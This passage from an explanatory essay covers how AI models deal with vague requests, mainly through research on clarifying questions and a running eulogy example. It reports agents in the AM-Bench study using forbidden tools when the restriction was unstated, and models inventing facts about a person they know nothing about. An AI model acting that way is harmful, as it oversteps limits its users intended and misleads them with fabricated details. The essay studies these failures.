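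Saparina and Lapata compare their method with an earlier system that asks questions. Their model's answers were closer to the correct ones, with a similarity of 83.0 per cent, compared with 75.1 for the earlier system. However, the two systems were built on different models, and the earlier one used a model to play the user, so the comparison is weak evidence that offering a list works better than asking questions.

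The main difficulty with personal writing is the number of possible readings. Saparina and Lapata allowed up to five and suggest that questions may suit requests with more. A request to write something for a funeral leaves open the form, length, tone, audience and more. Seven such choices with three options each would give 2,187 combinations. A model could still offer versions that differ in one important way, such as a solemn speech and a funny one. Verbalized sampling is one way to get versions that are really different.

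Offering several versions works best if the user can recognise what they want when they see it. In the logs of real conversations, people who wanted a catchy product name or subject line often asked for more options. But more versions can't supply missing facts. If a user asks for a eulogy for their father and the model knows nothing about him, it will invent a different man in each version.

### Whether models know what to ask

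In the coding study, the questions came from differences between replies, but a model could instead work out for itself what is missing. Huang and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with a guessing game and problems in logic, mathematics, biology and medicine.

They measured how incomplete a problem was by the smallest number of missing facts that would always settle it. Suppose a hidden animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three facts are always enough to identify it: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If the animal is a shark, a player who asks about gills first needs only that one fact.

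When asked how many facts were missing from an incomplete logic problem, models answered "none" less than 1 per cent of the time. When two facts were missing, their answers were too low more than four times as often as too high. Choosing the right facts was harder still. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40 per cent of problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20 per cent of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to choose helped only a little. They could solve the same problems when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so poor reasoning did not cause these errors.

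The instructions may explain why this result differs from the coding study, in which models often went ahead as if nothing were missing. In the logic test, the models were told to look for gaps, while in the coding study they were told to write a program. A model may be able to find a gap when asked about it, yet pass over it when told to produce something. Neither study compared the two instructions on the same task. Still, it takes a user little effort to ask, "What would you need to know before you write this?"

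Models usually obtained more of the necessary facts by asking questions over several turns than by asking the same number all at once, presumably because one answer can suggest the next question. A poor first question did little harm if the second was good. The more common problem was that models stopped asking too soon. On some mathematics problems, models that could ask only one question at a time stopped early and guessed.

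In the guessing game, models narrowed the possibilities quickly at first but had trouble separating the last few. Something similar could happen when a model interviews a user about their father. It might learn from three questions that he drove a bus, disliked church and had two sons, which is enough for a competent speech, but one that would fit many men. It would have to keep asking to learn the story that people at the depot still tell. This is speculation, though, because unlike a eulogy, these tests all had a fixed set of facts that made an answer complete.

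### Rules that nobody stated

Some gaps in instructions are harder to notice than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared several kinds using 48 computer tasks for agents, such as setting access permissions on a folder or writing a report from sales records. Each task had one complete set of instructions and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (the files and other information needed for the task) or the restrictions were vague or missing.

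Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through these in four harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and controls what information it receives). Three attempts at each made 20,160 runs. The researchers checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it respected the restrictions in the complete instructions.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Respected the restrictions | Did both |
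|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

For the last row, the researchers deliberately put forbidden tools within reach and then removed the sentence forbidding them, so an agent could obey the rule only through caution, luck or asking. The zero therefore doesn't show that agents disregard rules. The more useful result is that the agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, whereas a missing goal usually stopped them.

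They also seldom asked about restrictions. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by assuming that any run with a question would have gone as well as one with complete instructions. On that assumption, success would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when the restrictions were missing. Complete instructions led to success about three quarters of the time, which implies that agents asked a question in only about 4 per cent of the runs with missing restrictions.

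The harness made a large difference to how often agents asked questions. When instructions were incomplete, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 per cent of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses. If chat products work similarly, users of one product could get many more questions than users of another built on the same model.

Personal writing has unstated restrictions too. Suppose the family has agreed not to mention the father's first marriage, but the notes the son pastes in include it. He would easily notice if he had left out his father's name, because the draft would have a blank or the wrong name. But if he leaves out the agreement, the draft may mention the marriage and still look finished, and if he is tired, he may not notice before a relative reads it. He needs to mention restrictions like this himself, because a model has little reason to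 ask about them.

### What a question costs

Pu and colleagues say that questions interrupt the user, delay the work and, if there are too many, make the user trust the system less. They argue that a model should ask only when the value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks. Their agents did much better when they could ask questions. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate, for example, rose by 13 percentage points with one detail deleted and by 42 points with two. A model that knew the deleted details played the user and answered at once, so the experiment measured the benefits of questions much better than their drawbacks. GPT-5.2 asked more questions than it needed to, and the Gemini models asked too few.

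To decide which details to delete, Pu and colleagues had a model rate each one from 0 to 1 for how much it mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. They combined the ratings like this:

priority = importance × (1 − guessability)

The same formula would be a sensible way to decide what to ask. The table applies it to the funeral request, with invented ratings.

| Missing detail | Importance | Guessability | Priority |
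|---|---|---|---|
| What the father did and was like | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the service is religious | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Whether to thank people for coming | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The model should ask about the father first, and asking about thanking people would waste the son's time. For a birthday poem, few details would be worth asking about, because most gaps are matters of taste and nearly any choice will do.

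As a rough comparison, again with invented numbers, suppose a user takes half a minute to answer a question about a poem and one minute to read and reject a wrong one. If the model guesses wrong 40 per cent of the time, guessing wastes 0.4 minutes on average, which is less than the time needed to answer a question, so the model should write the poem. If the user dislikes it, they have also learned something about what they want.

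Suppose the son needs five minutes to answer questions about his father, and that if the model guesses instead, there is a 30 per cent chance that an invented fact survives into the speech he reads out. If he would work for an hour to avoid that, guessing is as bad as losing 18 minutes on average, and asking is clearly better. If he checks every line and this reduces the chance to 3 per cent, the average loss falls to under two minutes, plus the time for checking. The value of a question therefore depends largely on how carefully people read drafts, and the study of cover letters with planted errors gives little reason for confidence that they read carefully. A wrong guess in an early draft may also persist through later ones, which adds to the loss.

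Users may still prefer the quick draft. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced one model's thinking time because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". Waiting is different from answering questions, though, and someone who wants a fast answer about a recipe may feel differently about a funeral. In the trial with thank-you letters, people found suggested wording easier to use than questions, but both kinds of help came during writing, so the trial doesn't show whether people would put up with three questions before a first draft.

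The model can write the speech at once without inventing facts if it leaves marked blanks, such as "[a story from the depot]", wherever it would have to make something up. The son gets a structure to react to, and he is unlikely to read out a blank by accident. A note listing the model's assumptions is less safe, because he may copy the speech without it, and even if he reads the note, he still has to find the sentences it refers to.

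He can ask for this himself: "Before you write, ask me the five things you most need to know about him, one at a time. Then leave a blank for anything I haven't told you." Specifying a number may stop the model from asking too few questions, although the logic tests suggest that it won't make the questions much better. If none of the five is about the first marriage, he will have to mention it himself.
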